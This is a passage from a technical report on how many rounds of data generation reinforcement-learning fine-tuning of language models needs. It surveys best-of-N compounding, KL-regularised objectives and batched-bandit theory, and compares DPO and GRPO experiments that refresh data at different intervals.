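which produces only correct rollouts. The success rate is 1 on every training prompt that the old policy ever solved, however rarely. In a second round the filter has nothing to remove, so the new dataset has the same distribution as the first and the policy stays where it is. A prompt with a success rate of exactly zero contributes no data in either round. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is log(1/p), which is 0.7 nats for a prompt solved half the time and 6.9 nats for one solved once in 1,000 attempts.

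So with a reliable correct-or-incorrect verifier, a second round is useful only if one of these assumptions fails. The largest model in the original RFT experiments may have been close to this fixed point. It didn't improve, and it already solved most of the training questions, so the filter changed little. But its solutions also lacked variety, which could explain the result just as well.

Developers can sample only a finite number of rollouts. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the probability that 64 independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^64, which is 94% when p is 0.1% and 27% when p is 2%. With 64 attempts at each of 10,000 prompts with a 0.1% success rate, the first dataset would contain correct answers to only about 620 prompts. If training on those answers raised the success rate on the remaining prompts to 2%, a second round of 64 attempts per prompt would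 solve about 73% of them. Reaching the same coverage in a single round would take about 1,290 attempts per prompt.

The increase from 0.1% to 2% on prompts that contributed no data is generalisation. The idealised calculation treats every prompt separately, so it leaves out generalisation and can't predict the size of the increase. Generalisation can also fail, as in the second round of ReST-EM on APPS. Accuracy on the training problems still rose in that round, so either the fit was imperfect or the samples were too few.

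Later rounds can also improve the policy if earlier training only partly fit the filtered distribution. The next dataset then comes from a better policy, and training can continue from there. But more updates on the first dataset might produce the same improvement until overfitting sets in, so an improvement in round two doesn't by itself show that a new dataset was necessary.

The result fails when the verifier is unreliable, even with perfect fitting. Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with a choice between two levers, a left one that pays out half the time and a right one that always pays out. A policy that picks at random produces a filtered dataset with twice as many right pulls as left, and SFT on it gives a policy that pulls right two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. Each further round doubles the odds of pulling right, which raises the average reward to 0.90, 0.94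 and 0.97 after two, three and four rounds. A test that sometimes passes faulty programs would have the same effect on a coding agent, as would an unpredictable website on a browsing agent.

### Trading rounds for rollouts

Graded scores have no single pass mark, so there is usually still something to gain after the first round. Suppose the developer samples N outputs per prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and trains on these winners. This is best-of-N distillation. Let F(y) be the probability that a rollout from the starting policy scores no higher than y. The best of N rollouts scores no higher than y only if all N do, which has probability F(y)^N. If training reproduces the winners' distribution exactly, a second round raises this function to the power N again, giving F(y)^(N²). After k rounds it is

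F(y)^(N^k),

which is what one round of best-of-N^k would give. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use this rule to avoid drawing huge numbers of samples at once. As *BOND* puts the rule into practice, a small N and a moving starting point replace one large N.

Four rounds of best-of-8, two of best-of-64 and one of best-of-4,096 therefore produce the same policy. They differ in how many datasets the developer commits to and how many rollouts it generates.

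| Schedule | Datasets to commit to | Rollouts per prompt, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, four rounds | 4 | 32 |
| Best-of-64, two rounds | 2 | 128 |
| Best-of-4,096, one round | 1 | 4,096 |

In this idealised setting, limiting training to one round would require 128 times as many rollouts to reach the same final policy. Limiting it to two would require only four times as many. A large developer could probably afford the fourfold increase, at least for short outputs with a cheap verifier. Showing when a minimum number of rounds is unavoidable requires different assumptions.

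The KL divergence of a best-of-n policy from its starting policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 7.3 nats for n = 4,096. Many papers had treated this expression as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value when the same output rarely appears twice among the n samples, which is plausible for long answers with distinct scores. It is a poor estimate when there are few possible outputs. In their example, a model is equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the most the policy can do is always answer correctly.

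Ties cause a similar problem for correct-or-incorrect scores. Compounding still works if the developer breaks ties at random, but the formula for the divergence overstates how far the model moves once most prompts have several correct samples.

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove in *Faster WIND* that, as the number of rounds of best-of-N grows, the policy converges to the starting policy restricted to its highest-scoring outputs. With a correct-or-incorrect verifier, a perfect filter reaches that distribution in one round. Best-of-N takes more rounds because it keeps an incorrect rollout whenever all N attempts fail, whereas the filter discards it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) states that a single round can make the trained model only as good as best-of-N sampling from the starting model.

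The weakest assumption is that SFT exactly distils best-of-N. Sessa and colleagues tested this on news summarisation with N = 8. When they trained with only the SFT loss on the winners, the model's outputs ranked lower among samples from the starting model than when they added a policy-gradient term or used one instead. That term needs rollouts from the current policy, so a developer couldn't commit to those rollouts in advance. If one round of SFT falls short of best-of-8, four rounds will not exactly equal best-of-4,096.

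Errors can also build up between rounds. When training a 4-billion-parameter model over a series of batches, *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) deliberately used only ten distillation steps, and the student did not fully fit its teacher in the first batch. Skipping distillation and continuing to train the teacher offline from batch to batch made steady improvement difficult. The compounding rule has no term for either problem.

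### Whether the reference moves

Many developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π,

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

If the developer makes the new policy the reference for the next round, the exponentials multiply. After k rounds the policy is proportional to π_0(y) exp(k r(y)/β), the same as after a single round with β/k. If the reference stays at π_0, every round has the same optimum as the first, and extra rounds can only bring the model closer to it.

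The table compares these cases on a prompt that the starting policy solves once in 1,000 attempts, assuming unlimited data and exact fitting. With β set to 0.5, a round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4. Success rates are in per cent.

| Rounds | Filter on correctness | Best-of-8 | KL penalty, moving reference | KL penalty, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
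| 1 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 29 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 98 | 75 | 0.7 |

The number of rounds alone is not enough to tell these columns apart. The iterative DPO of Pang and colleagues uses a moving reference, since each round compares the new model with the previous one. DPO learns from pairs and doesn't use the scores directly, so the multiplier in their experiments would be different, but the changes accumulate in the same way. Filtered SFT usually has no explicit penalty. *Agent Q* (2024) notes that only the limit on the number of training rounds then serves as one.

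*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula for image generators trained on the pictures that users of the previous generator chose to post online. In its model, a user picks one of K samples, each with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), and the next generator trains only on the chosen samples. As K becomes large, one generation multiplies the probability of each output by e^(r(x)) and rescales. After t generations, the result is the same as KL-regularised reinforcement learning from the first model with β = 1/t, even though nobody in the loop computes a reward or intends to optimise one.

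For finite K, they prove that the average of e^(r(x)) rises in each generation by at least

[(K − 1)/K] Var[e^(r(x))] / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. Progress is therefore fastest while the outputs still differ in quality. The average converges to its maximum and the variance to zero. If the starting model gives the best outputs some positive probability, the final distribution is the starting one restricted to those outputs, which agrees with the limit for best-of-N.

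The theorem assumes a fixed reward with an upper limit, unlimited samples and a model that can represent any distribution. The last assumption is the least realistic for a language model, because its weights are shared and raising the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of many others. The theorem also concerns the limit of many generations and does not establish how many are enough.

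Mixing in other data can limit how far training moves the model. Ferbach and colleagues show that if part of every dataset comes from a fixed reference distribution, the average reward still ends above its starting level, but the model stays within a bounded distance of the reference. If the reference supplies half of each dataset, for instance, a perfectly fitted model would produce reference outputs at least half the time, whatever the number of rounds. Yang, Mei and colleagues find a similar effect for best-of-N when each round blends the new policy with the starting one. A developer who adds human-written examples for different prompts would not face this limit, because the model's own selected answers would still be the only data on the prompts it is practising.

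### Preference data and the gap that theory does not predict

An equivalence result in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests that new rollouts should be useless for training on human preferences. The paper compares two ways of using one fixed set of human choices between outputs. The offline way trains the policy directly on the pairs, as DPO does. The online way first trains a reward model on the pairs, then optimises the policy against that model's scores on new rollouts. The paper proves that both lead to the same policy if optimisation is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the model can represent the best policy. New rollouts add no information about what people prefer, since the reward model was trained only on the original pairs.

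In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO outperformed offline DPO when they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both methods used the same starting checkpoint, preference data, optimiser and hyperparameters. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Online DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of preference data.

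They then tested several explanations. Neither extra training nor a difference in regularisation was the cause, because both arms took the same number of gradient steps and used the same kind of regularisation. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that redundant samples make optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when all the preference data came from one narrow source. Reward models did generalise better than policies trained on the same pairs, but the reason was still unexplained.

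*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favours the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn to judge from fewer examples, and optimising against it restricts the search to policies that are best under some simple judge. The published version (Swamy, 2026) describes the benefit as needing less data. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

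If this explanation is right, the gap should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, summaries were only two words long, and the online method gained about one point. In the second, the score counted how many words matched a particular human summary, so a judge would need to know that summary and could just as easily write it. The online method gained nothing there. Both results fit the explanation, but each task also changed what counts as a good summary, so they don't rule out every other cause.

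The label "online" is misleading for regulatory purposes. The experiment's online arm generated one dataset from a frozen policy, ranked it and trained on it. A developer could have hashed that dataset before training, so the 10-to-12-point advantage required only one data refresh, not continuous reinforcement learning. The experiment did not measure how much continuous refreshing would have added.

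The equivalence also requires that the judge learned everything from the original data. A verifier that runs programs doesn't meet this condition, because each execution provides information that no earlier dataset contained. New rollouts can therefore add information in every round for code and mathematics, even if optimisation is perfect and judging a solution is no easier than writing one.

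## What theory says about the number of rounds needed

If a developer has unlimited rollouts and a reliable verifier, a single round is enough. If rollouts are limited, the first dataset may contain no example of the best behaviour, and training on that dataset may be the only way to produce one with the rollouts available. The theory of limited adaptivity covers this situation. In it, a learner can collect plenty of data but can change its data-collecting policy only a few times, and the goal is to find the smallest number of changes that is enough. The data collected between two changes is a batch, which corresponds to a round.

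### Choosing between two options

The simplest problem in this theory is the two-armed bandit. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) presents it as a clinical trial. Doctors have two treatments with unknown average benefits and treat T patients in M batches, seeing the results only at the end of each batch. Their regret is the total benefit lost compared with giving every patient the better treatment.

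In the method that Perchet and colleagues propose, half of each batch gets each treatment until a statistical test finds a winner, and then all remaining patients get the winner. If there is still no winner before the last batch, everyone in it gets the treatment with the higher average so far. With well-chosen batch sizes, the worst-case regret grows roughly as

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

The exponent is easiest to derive for two batches. If the first batch has t of the T patients, chance variation can hide a difference of about 1/√t between the treatments. Giving the remaining patients the worse treatment then adds up to T/√t to the regret. If the difference is large, the first batch adds about t. These two amounts are equal when t = T^(2/3), which gives a regret of about T^(2/3).

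| Batches | Exponent | Regret for a million patients, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 1,600 |
| no limit | 0.5 | 1,000 |

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extend the formula to any number of options and prove that no method can do much better. With about log log T batches, where T is the number of patients, a learner does about as well as one with no limit on batches, so squaring the number of patients adds only about one batch. Choosing batch sizes based on earlier results barely helps. Meeting a stricter standard, which requires much lower regret when one option is clearly better, takes about log T batches. For a million patients, log T is about 14 and log log T is about 3, ignoring constant factors.

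Unlike a doctor testing treatments, a developer generating training data loses only computing time on a bad rollout, so what matters is the final policy. Perchet and colleagues show that after t trials split evenly between two options, the probability of picking the worse one is at most exp(−tΔ²/16), where Δ is the difference between their average rewards. With 10,000 trials and success rates 10 percentage points apart, this bound is about 0.2%. One batch is therefore enough to choose between options that the learner can try from the start. More batches become necessary when the learner has to master one part of a task before it can attempt the next.

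### Tasks with many steps

The horizon H is the number of actions in a rollout, and A is the number of possible actions at each step. Theorists usually begin with the tabular case, in which a task has a finite number of situations, or states, and the learner keeps a separate estimate for each.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) surveys these results. It describes an algorithm that comes close to the regret of a learner with no limit on batches, using about H log log T batches, where T is now the number of rollouts. The algorithm first explores the task step by step to learn how to reach each state, then repeatedly discards any policy whose best plausible score is below another policy's worst plausible score.

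Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, need only about H + log log T batches, even with every batch length fixed in advance. They also prove that any algorithm with regret of order √T needs at least the order of

H/log_A(T) + log log T

batches. The second term already appears in the bandit problem. The first is the price of exploring a task whose later steps are out of reach until the learner has mastered the earlier ones.

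Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, ignore regret and ask only for a good final policy, which is closer to a developer's aim. They count deployments, in each of which the learner collects up to N rollouts with a policy chosen beforehand. N stays fixed throughout and may grow only polynomially with the size of the task and the required accuracy. They assume that d known features describe every state and action, and that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. For any algorithm, they prove, some task of this kind requires at least the order of

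H/⌈log_d(NH)⌉

deployments. This bound covers policies that choose at random, as language models do. For deterministic policies it rises to the order of dH, because each deployment then explores only about one of the task's dH independent directions.

The argument is that a learner without a good policy for the early steps gathers almost no data about the later ones. In the Atari game Breakout, for instance, a beginner never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone. Each deployment extends the learner's knowledge by only about log_d(NH) steps. The argument requires a limit on N, because with exponentially many rollouts a single deployment of random actions would cover everything. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that succeeds in H deployments, but it needs more rollouts when some features are hard to reach.

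Extra deployments can save a lot of data. For deterministic policies, the guarantee of Huang and colleagues requires about H⁹d⁶/ε⁴ rollouts per deployment with 2dH deployments, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in score. Tripling the number of deployments to 6dH reduces this to about H⁵d^3.6/ε^2.4 rollouts per deployment.

The number of batches needed also depends on their timing. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation under Adaptivity Constraints* (Wang, Zhou and Gu, 2021) studies the same kind of linear task, measuring regret over T individual actions. With batches of equal length, its method matches a fully adaptive one in about √(T/(dH)) batches. A learner that can switch policy whenever its data justify it needs only about dH log T switches. With d = H = 10 and ten billion actions, that is 10,000 equal batches or 2,300 freely timed switches, ignoring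 constants.

*Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that some problems with d-dimensional linear function approximation need at least on the order of log log d batches if the number of queries is polynomial in d. Moving from one batch to two therefore does not always make learning sample-efficient, because even an adaptive method can use too few batches.

### A combination lock

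A lock with 60 steps illustrates the dependence on H. At each step, the learner chooses one of 10 digits. A wrong digit ends the attempt, and the learner sees how many steps it completed. Each round allows a million rollouts.

In the first round the learner guesses at random, so each attempt gets the first six digits right with probability 10⁻⁶, and on average one of the million attempts gets that far. The developer keeps the longest successful sequence and trains on it until the model reproduces it reliably. In the second round the model starts every attempt with those six digits and guesses from the seventh onwards. Each round adds about six digits, so the 60-digit lock takes about ten rounds. The first term of the lower bound gives the same number, since 60/log₁₀(1,000,000) = 10.

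Using fewer rounds would require far more rollouts. To finish in five rounds, the learner would have to open 12 steps per round, which takes about 10¹² rollouts each time. Halving the number of rounds squares the number of rollouts per round, as it does when best-of-N compounds. With continuous training, the learner updates as soon as it opens a new step, so it needs about ten attempts per step. That is at most about 600 attempts on average for the whole lock, compared with ten million for the ten-round learner.

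A pretrained model picks the right action more often than random guessing would. Suppose it gives the right action a probability q at every step, and that training on the early steps doesn't change its probabilities at later ones. The best of a million rollouts will then get about log(1,000,000)/log(1/q) steps past those the model has already learned.

| Probability of the right action | New steps per round | Approximate rounds for 60 steps |
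|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 1 |

The number of rounds thus depends on how likely the starting model is to produce the whole solution. If it succeeds with probability p, the perfectly filtered policy is log(1/p) nats away from it, and a round of N rollouts can cover roughly log N nats, or 13.8 for a million rollouts. The blind guesser is 138 nats from a policy that always opens the lock, while the model with q = 0.8 is 13.4 nats away.

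This budget works only if the difficulty is spread over many steps. If 59 steps are easy but the model chooses the right action at the hard one only once in a billion attempts, the learner can't split that difficulty across rounds. It would need about a thousand rounds of a million rollouts to see one success, unless training on other tasks made the action more likely.

Rewards matter as much as the prior. The blind learner makes progress only because its reward measures how far each attempt got. If the reward depends only on whether the whole lock opened, all the attempts in the first round fail and the filtered dataset is empty, so ten rounds would be no better than one. Continuous reinforcement learning would fail too, because every rollout would get the same score and the policy gradient would not favour any rollout over another.

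More detailed feedback reduces the number of rounds needed. If a wrong digit does not end the attempt and the verifier scores every digit separately, ten rollouts (all zeros, all ones and so on) reveal the whole combination in one round. Starting some attempts partway through the task also helps. Huang and colleagues note that the number of deployments can fall if the initial states cover the whole task well. A developer training a software agent could create such starting points from programmers' half-finished work.

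### Rounds of preference learning

Learning from preferences raises a similar problem, because comparisons between poor outputs may reveal little about the best ones. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with rejection sampling, in which a developer draws outputs from the starting model and accepts each with a probability that rises with its reward. The accepted outputs then follow the optimal distribution for a given KL penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 and a reward gap of 1 between a typical output and the best one, the developer accepts about one sample in 22,000. Moving through 11 intermediate policies raises the acceptance rate at every stage above 0.367, or more than one in three. With only two stages, the rate is about one in 150 at each. The rates for multiple stages assume that training reproduces every intermediate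 policy exactly.

Xiong and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of rounds. They assume that the reward is a linear function of d known features, and that the probability of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward (the Bradley–Terry model). In each round, the learner chooses one policy that performs best under its current estimate of the reward, and a second whose outputs have the most uncertain reward relative to the first policy's. People compare outputs from the two policies, and the learner updates its estimate.

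With d features, the estimate can be wrong in only d independent directions, so large surprises can't continue for long. The theorem uses a number of rounds T that satisfies T ≥ d log T, which is about 36 rounds for 10 features and 650 for 100. It proves that this many rounds are sufficient, but not that they are necessary.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, January 2026) analyses DPO when each round's pairs come from the latest policy, and finds that far fewer rounds are needed. The argument is about coverage, which measures how well the sampling policy's outputs represent the differences that matter under the target policy. When coverage is poor, the coverage coefficient C is large and the learner needs more comparisons. If the first batch is large enough, training brings the policy closer to the target, where coverage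 is better. The next batch is therefore more informative, and the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round.

On-policy DPO needs about log(R/ε) rounds to reduce the error from R to ε, and each round needs on the order of C or R²/ε² comparisons, whichever is larger. A learner that takes all its pairs from the starting policy needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. Even with more rounds, the first batch must be large because the starting policy generates it.

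Under the theorem, the developer can also run fewer rounds by collecting more data in each. To reduce the error a hundredfold, they could run seven rounds that each halve it, or two that each cut it to a tenth. When coverage determines the batch size, the formula makes each batch 25 times as large in the two-round version and the total amount of data about seven times as large. The increase per round is much smaller than in the combination lock, where going from ten rounds to five multiplied the rollouts per round by a million.

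Kim and colleagues also describe a way to guarantee convergence in exactly two rounds. Before training, they compute a fixed distribution of prompts and responses that covers all the feature directions well. Half of the data in each round comes from this distribution and the other half from the current policy. The number of comparisons per round then grows as dR²/ε² and no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers the target. A developer could prepare the fixed-distribution half of both datasets before the first run, but the other half of the second dataset has to come from the updated policy, so the developer would publish two dataset commitments.

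These guarantees hold only under demanding conditions. The policy must be a linear softmax model, which multiplies the starting probabilities by the exponential of a linear function of known features, and the target policy must also have this form. Preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model without labelling errors, training must minimise the DPO loss exactly, and the true rewards must be bounded. The result for log(R/ε) rounds also requires the target policy's outputs to vary in every feature direction, which the two-round design does not require.

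In both versions, the DPO loss keeps the starting model as its reference. The theorems therefore do not directly cover the iterative DPO of Pang and colleagues, which changes the reference between rounds.

### Applying the bounds to language models

For a neural network, it isn't even clear what the horizon H should be. An agent that repairs software with 100 commands of 500 tokens each has a horizon of 100 if a step is a command and 50,000 if a step is a token. With the token horizon, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a million rollouts, the first term of the tabular lower bound is about 42,000 rounds. That is useless as a forecast, because a pretrained model already assigns high probability to most of the right tokens. Counting commands gives a more sensible horizon, but then the number of possible actions at each step is practically unlimited.

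The feature dimension d is also hard to determine. The theorems assume that the learner knows the features and that they stay fixed, but a neural network changes its internal features during training. Yin and colleagues listed learning in about log log T batches as an open problem even for linear tasks, and knew of no algorithm that did so for more general tasks.

A lower bound shows that some task of a given kind is hard, but a developer's task may be much easier. An upper bound applies to a particular algorithm, which often explores deliberately in ways that expert iteration and rejection-sampling fine-tuning do not. Many of these algorithms are also impractical. Yin and colleagues describe most low-adaptivity methods as computationally inefficient even in the tabular case, and Kim and colleagues' two-round design requires a separate calculation for every prompt.

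The bounds for tabular and linear tasks don't account for generalisation in neural networks, which is their largest omission, as it was in the calculation for one perfect round. Success on easier tasks can reduce the number of rounds that harder ones need, but training can also damage abilities that later steps require.

A regulator therefore can't derive a cap on rounds from these theorems alone. With a million rollouts per round, the same 60-step task takes ten rounds for a model that guesses blindly and one for a model that is right 80% of the time at each step. A cap that limits today's model on a long task might not limit a more accurate successor.

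## Controlled comparisons of few rounds and continuous refreshing

The theory doesn't determine how many rounds a language model needs, so researchers have to measure it. A clean experiment would train copies of one model on the same prompts for the same number of updates, and vary only how often newer weights replace the ones generating the data. Three published experiments come close. In two, training with far fewer datasets roughly matched frequent refreshing. In the third, three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning closed less than a third of the gap between a single round and reinforcement learning. All three used models with at most 8 billion parameters and tasks that take a single answer.

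### DPO with fewer refreshes

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on about 257,000 mathematics problems from the NuminaMath collection. For each update, the generating model attempts 64 problems and a program checks the answers. The program pairs a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one, skipping problems where the attempts are all correct or all incorrect. DPO then trains the model on these pairs. The researchers varied the number of updates between refreshes, and also ran GRPO with a refresh at every update. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Math500 (competition problems), held-out NuminaMath problems, and AMC23 (problems from an American school competition).

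| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| DPO | no refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Fully online DPO gained 11.3 points on Math500. Offline DPO, which used only data from the starting model, gained 6.3 points, or 56% of that. Refreshing the data every 100 updates recovered the whole gain. On the NuminaMath problems, offline DPO achieved 44% of the online gain, and refreshing every 100 updates achieved 95%. The differences between refresh intervals of 1, 10 and 100 updates are too small to rank them. The standard errors on Math500 are more than a point, and they cover only the randomness in sampling answers from a trained model, not variation between training runs.

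The offline run also differed in keeping the starting model as its DPO reference policy throughout, whereas the other DPO runs updated theirs at every refresh. Updating the reference lets changes accumulate from round to round, so some of the five-point gap could come from those updates and not from fresher data.

Lanchantin and colleagues don't give the length of the mathematics runs, so the number of datasets is unknown. With 100 updates between refreshes, each dataset would cover 6,400 problems. One pass through the whole collection would then take about 40 datasets, compared with about 4,000 when refreshing at every update.

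The number of datasets is known for the instruction-following runs. The same model trained for 1,500 updates on 1,000 user requests to a chatbot, with 32 requests per update, so each request came up about 48 times. A reward model picked the best and worst responses for each pair. Every DPO run kept the starting model as its reference, which avoids the complication in the mathematics runs. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

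| Updates between refreshes | Datasets | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | – | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| no refresh | 1 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| 10 | 150 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| 5 | 300 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

On AlpacaEval, training on 150 datasets recovered 94% of the online gain, compared with 24% for a single dataset. On Arena-Hard, training on 150 datasets recovered 67%, but the shortfall may depend on the judge. When an older version of GPT-4 judged the same benchmark, the run with 150 datasets scored 59.4 and the online run scored 60.1.

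An interval of 100 would have needed only 15 datasets, but Lanchantin and colleagues found it too unstable with their settings for this task. That doesn't establish that 15 datasets are too few. With 1,000 requests, 100 updates go through the set about three times before the model refreshes. The researchers also found that raising a small constant in the optimiser made sudden divergence less common, and this constant was 10,000 times smaller in the instruction-following runs than in the mathematics runs. They report no run on this task that combines the longer interval with the more stable settings.

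Frequent refreshing may also make the exact DPO loss less important. Adding an SFT term on the correct answer did not help in the online and semi-online mathematics runs, but Pang and colleagues lost 11 points without it after one round of iterative DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute the difference to the probability of the correct answers, which did not fall much in their runs even without the term.

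### GRPO with four datasets instead of 1,024

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, ran a similar test with GRPO and far longer intervals. Their standard version generates 1,024 datasets of rollouts over 4,096 updates, making four updates on each. They compared it with runs that generate four datasets and make 1,024 updates on each. Every update uses eight rollouts for each of 32 prompts, so both schedules use about a million rollouts in total, and each of the four larger datasets contains about 262,000.

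A developer could commit to these datasets under the rule. Each dataset contains the prompts, the rollouts, their scores relative to other rollouts for the same prompt, and the generating policy's log-probability for every token. All of this exists before the first update on that dataset.

The table gives the average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. Tian and colleagues call their modified version of the algorithm μ-GRPO. M2PO is an earlier method by Zheng, Zhao and Chen that masks tokens whose probability ratios vary too much.

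| Model | GRPO, 1,024 datasets | GRPO, 4 datasets | M2PO, 4 datasets | μ-GRPO, 4 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 |

With the standard loss, cutting the number of datasets to four lowered performance by 4.0 to 9.1 points. With μ-GRPO, four datasets did at least as well as 1,024 on four of the five models. On the fifth, Qwen3-Base-8B, μ-GRPO fell 2.1 points short. But M2PO with four datasets came within 0.2 points of standard GRPO on that model, so the shortfall probably comes more from μ-GRPO's loss than from the schedule.

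### How the correction works

GRPO corrects for old data with the ratio of each token's current probability to its original one. To prevent large policy changes, the standard loss clips this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. A token stops contributing to the update once its probability rises above 1.2 times the original in an above-average rollout, or falls below 0.8 times the original in a below-average one. This affects hardly any tokens after a few updates but many more after hundreds, and Tian and colleagues found that learning levelled off at a lower accuracy as the clipped fraction grew. This explains why plain GRPO reached only 41.8 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

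Widening the range to 0–5 restored fast early progress, so the old rollouts still contained useful information. But the model collapsed later in training. Just before the collapse, the average ratio for tokens in below-average rollouts dropped sharply, because the model had been lowering the probability of the same failures for hundreds of updates.

The collapse comes from a shortcut in the correction. Suppose a failed rollout has 500 tokens, and training has made the 50th token 100,000 times less probable. The current policy would then almost never reach the remaining 450 tokens in that context. An exact correction would multiply their weights by the ratios of all the tokens before them, making their influence negligible. GRPO uses only each token's own ratio, which may still be close to 1, so it keeps lowering the probability of those 450 tokens in a context that almost never arises. These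 updates change shared parameters, so they also affect the policy in contexts that do arise.

To test this explanation, Tian and colleagues removed different parts of the failed rollouts from training. Removing only the tokens that had become extremely improbable did not prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens that came after the first improbable one did. The final version of μ-GRPO keeps the wide clipping range and drops a below-average rollout from an update if any of its tokens has fallen below one ten-thousandth of its original probability. This removes only 0.2% to 4% of all tokens, averaged over the four datasets. The wide range still needs an upper limit. Without one, accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 48.0 to 43.6.

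The method depends on the stored probabilities. With only the text of the rollouts, the training software would have to run the old checkpoint again to calculate the ratios.

### From 1,024 datasets to one

Standard GRPO and μ-GRPO differ in both the loss and the number of datasets. Tian and colleagues also ran the modified loss on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with other schedules, always for 4,096 updates.

| Datasets | Modified loss | Standard GRPO |
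|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| 8 | 47.3 | not reported |
| 4 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| 2 | 46.1 | not reported |
| 1 | 45.7 | not reported |

With the modified loss, going from 1,024 datasets to four made no visible difference, but using only one lowered the score by 2.0 points. The run with one dataset scored 1.6 points lower than standard GRPO with 1,024 datasets.

The share of the training gain that one dataset recovered depends on the untrained model's score, which Tian and colleagues do not report for mathematics. If the untrained model scored no higher than 41.8, the score plain GRPO reached with four datasets, then one dataset recovered at least 71% of standard GRPO's gain. If the model scored below about 31, the share was at least 90%.

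They also tried a smaller single dataset, with eight rollouts for each of roughly 40,000 prompts, or about 320,000 rollouts. One pass through it in batches of 32 prompts took 1,259 updates and gave a score of 44.2. Batches of 256 prompts gave only 157 updates and a score of 41.9. More updates on the same data therefore helped more than keeping the policy close to the one that generated the data. The million-rollout dataset gave a higher score of 45.7. That fits the theoretical trade-off between rounds and rollouts, although the larger dataset also allowed more than three times as many updates.

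In a coding test where the starting score is known, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B began at 8.2% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, with a problem counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Standard GRPO raised the score to 39.3%, and μ-GRPO with four datasets raised it to 38.6%, which is 98% of the gain. μ-GRPO also cut training time from 98.9 hours to 45.7 because the computers switched between generation and training far less often. On the mathematics tasks, it made training about 1.5 times as fast on average. Developers would therefore have a reason to use a few large datasets even without a rule that encouraged it.

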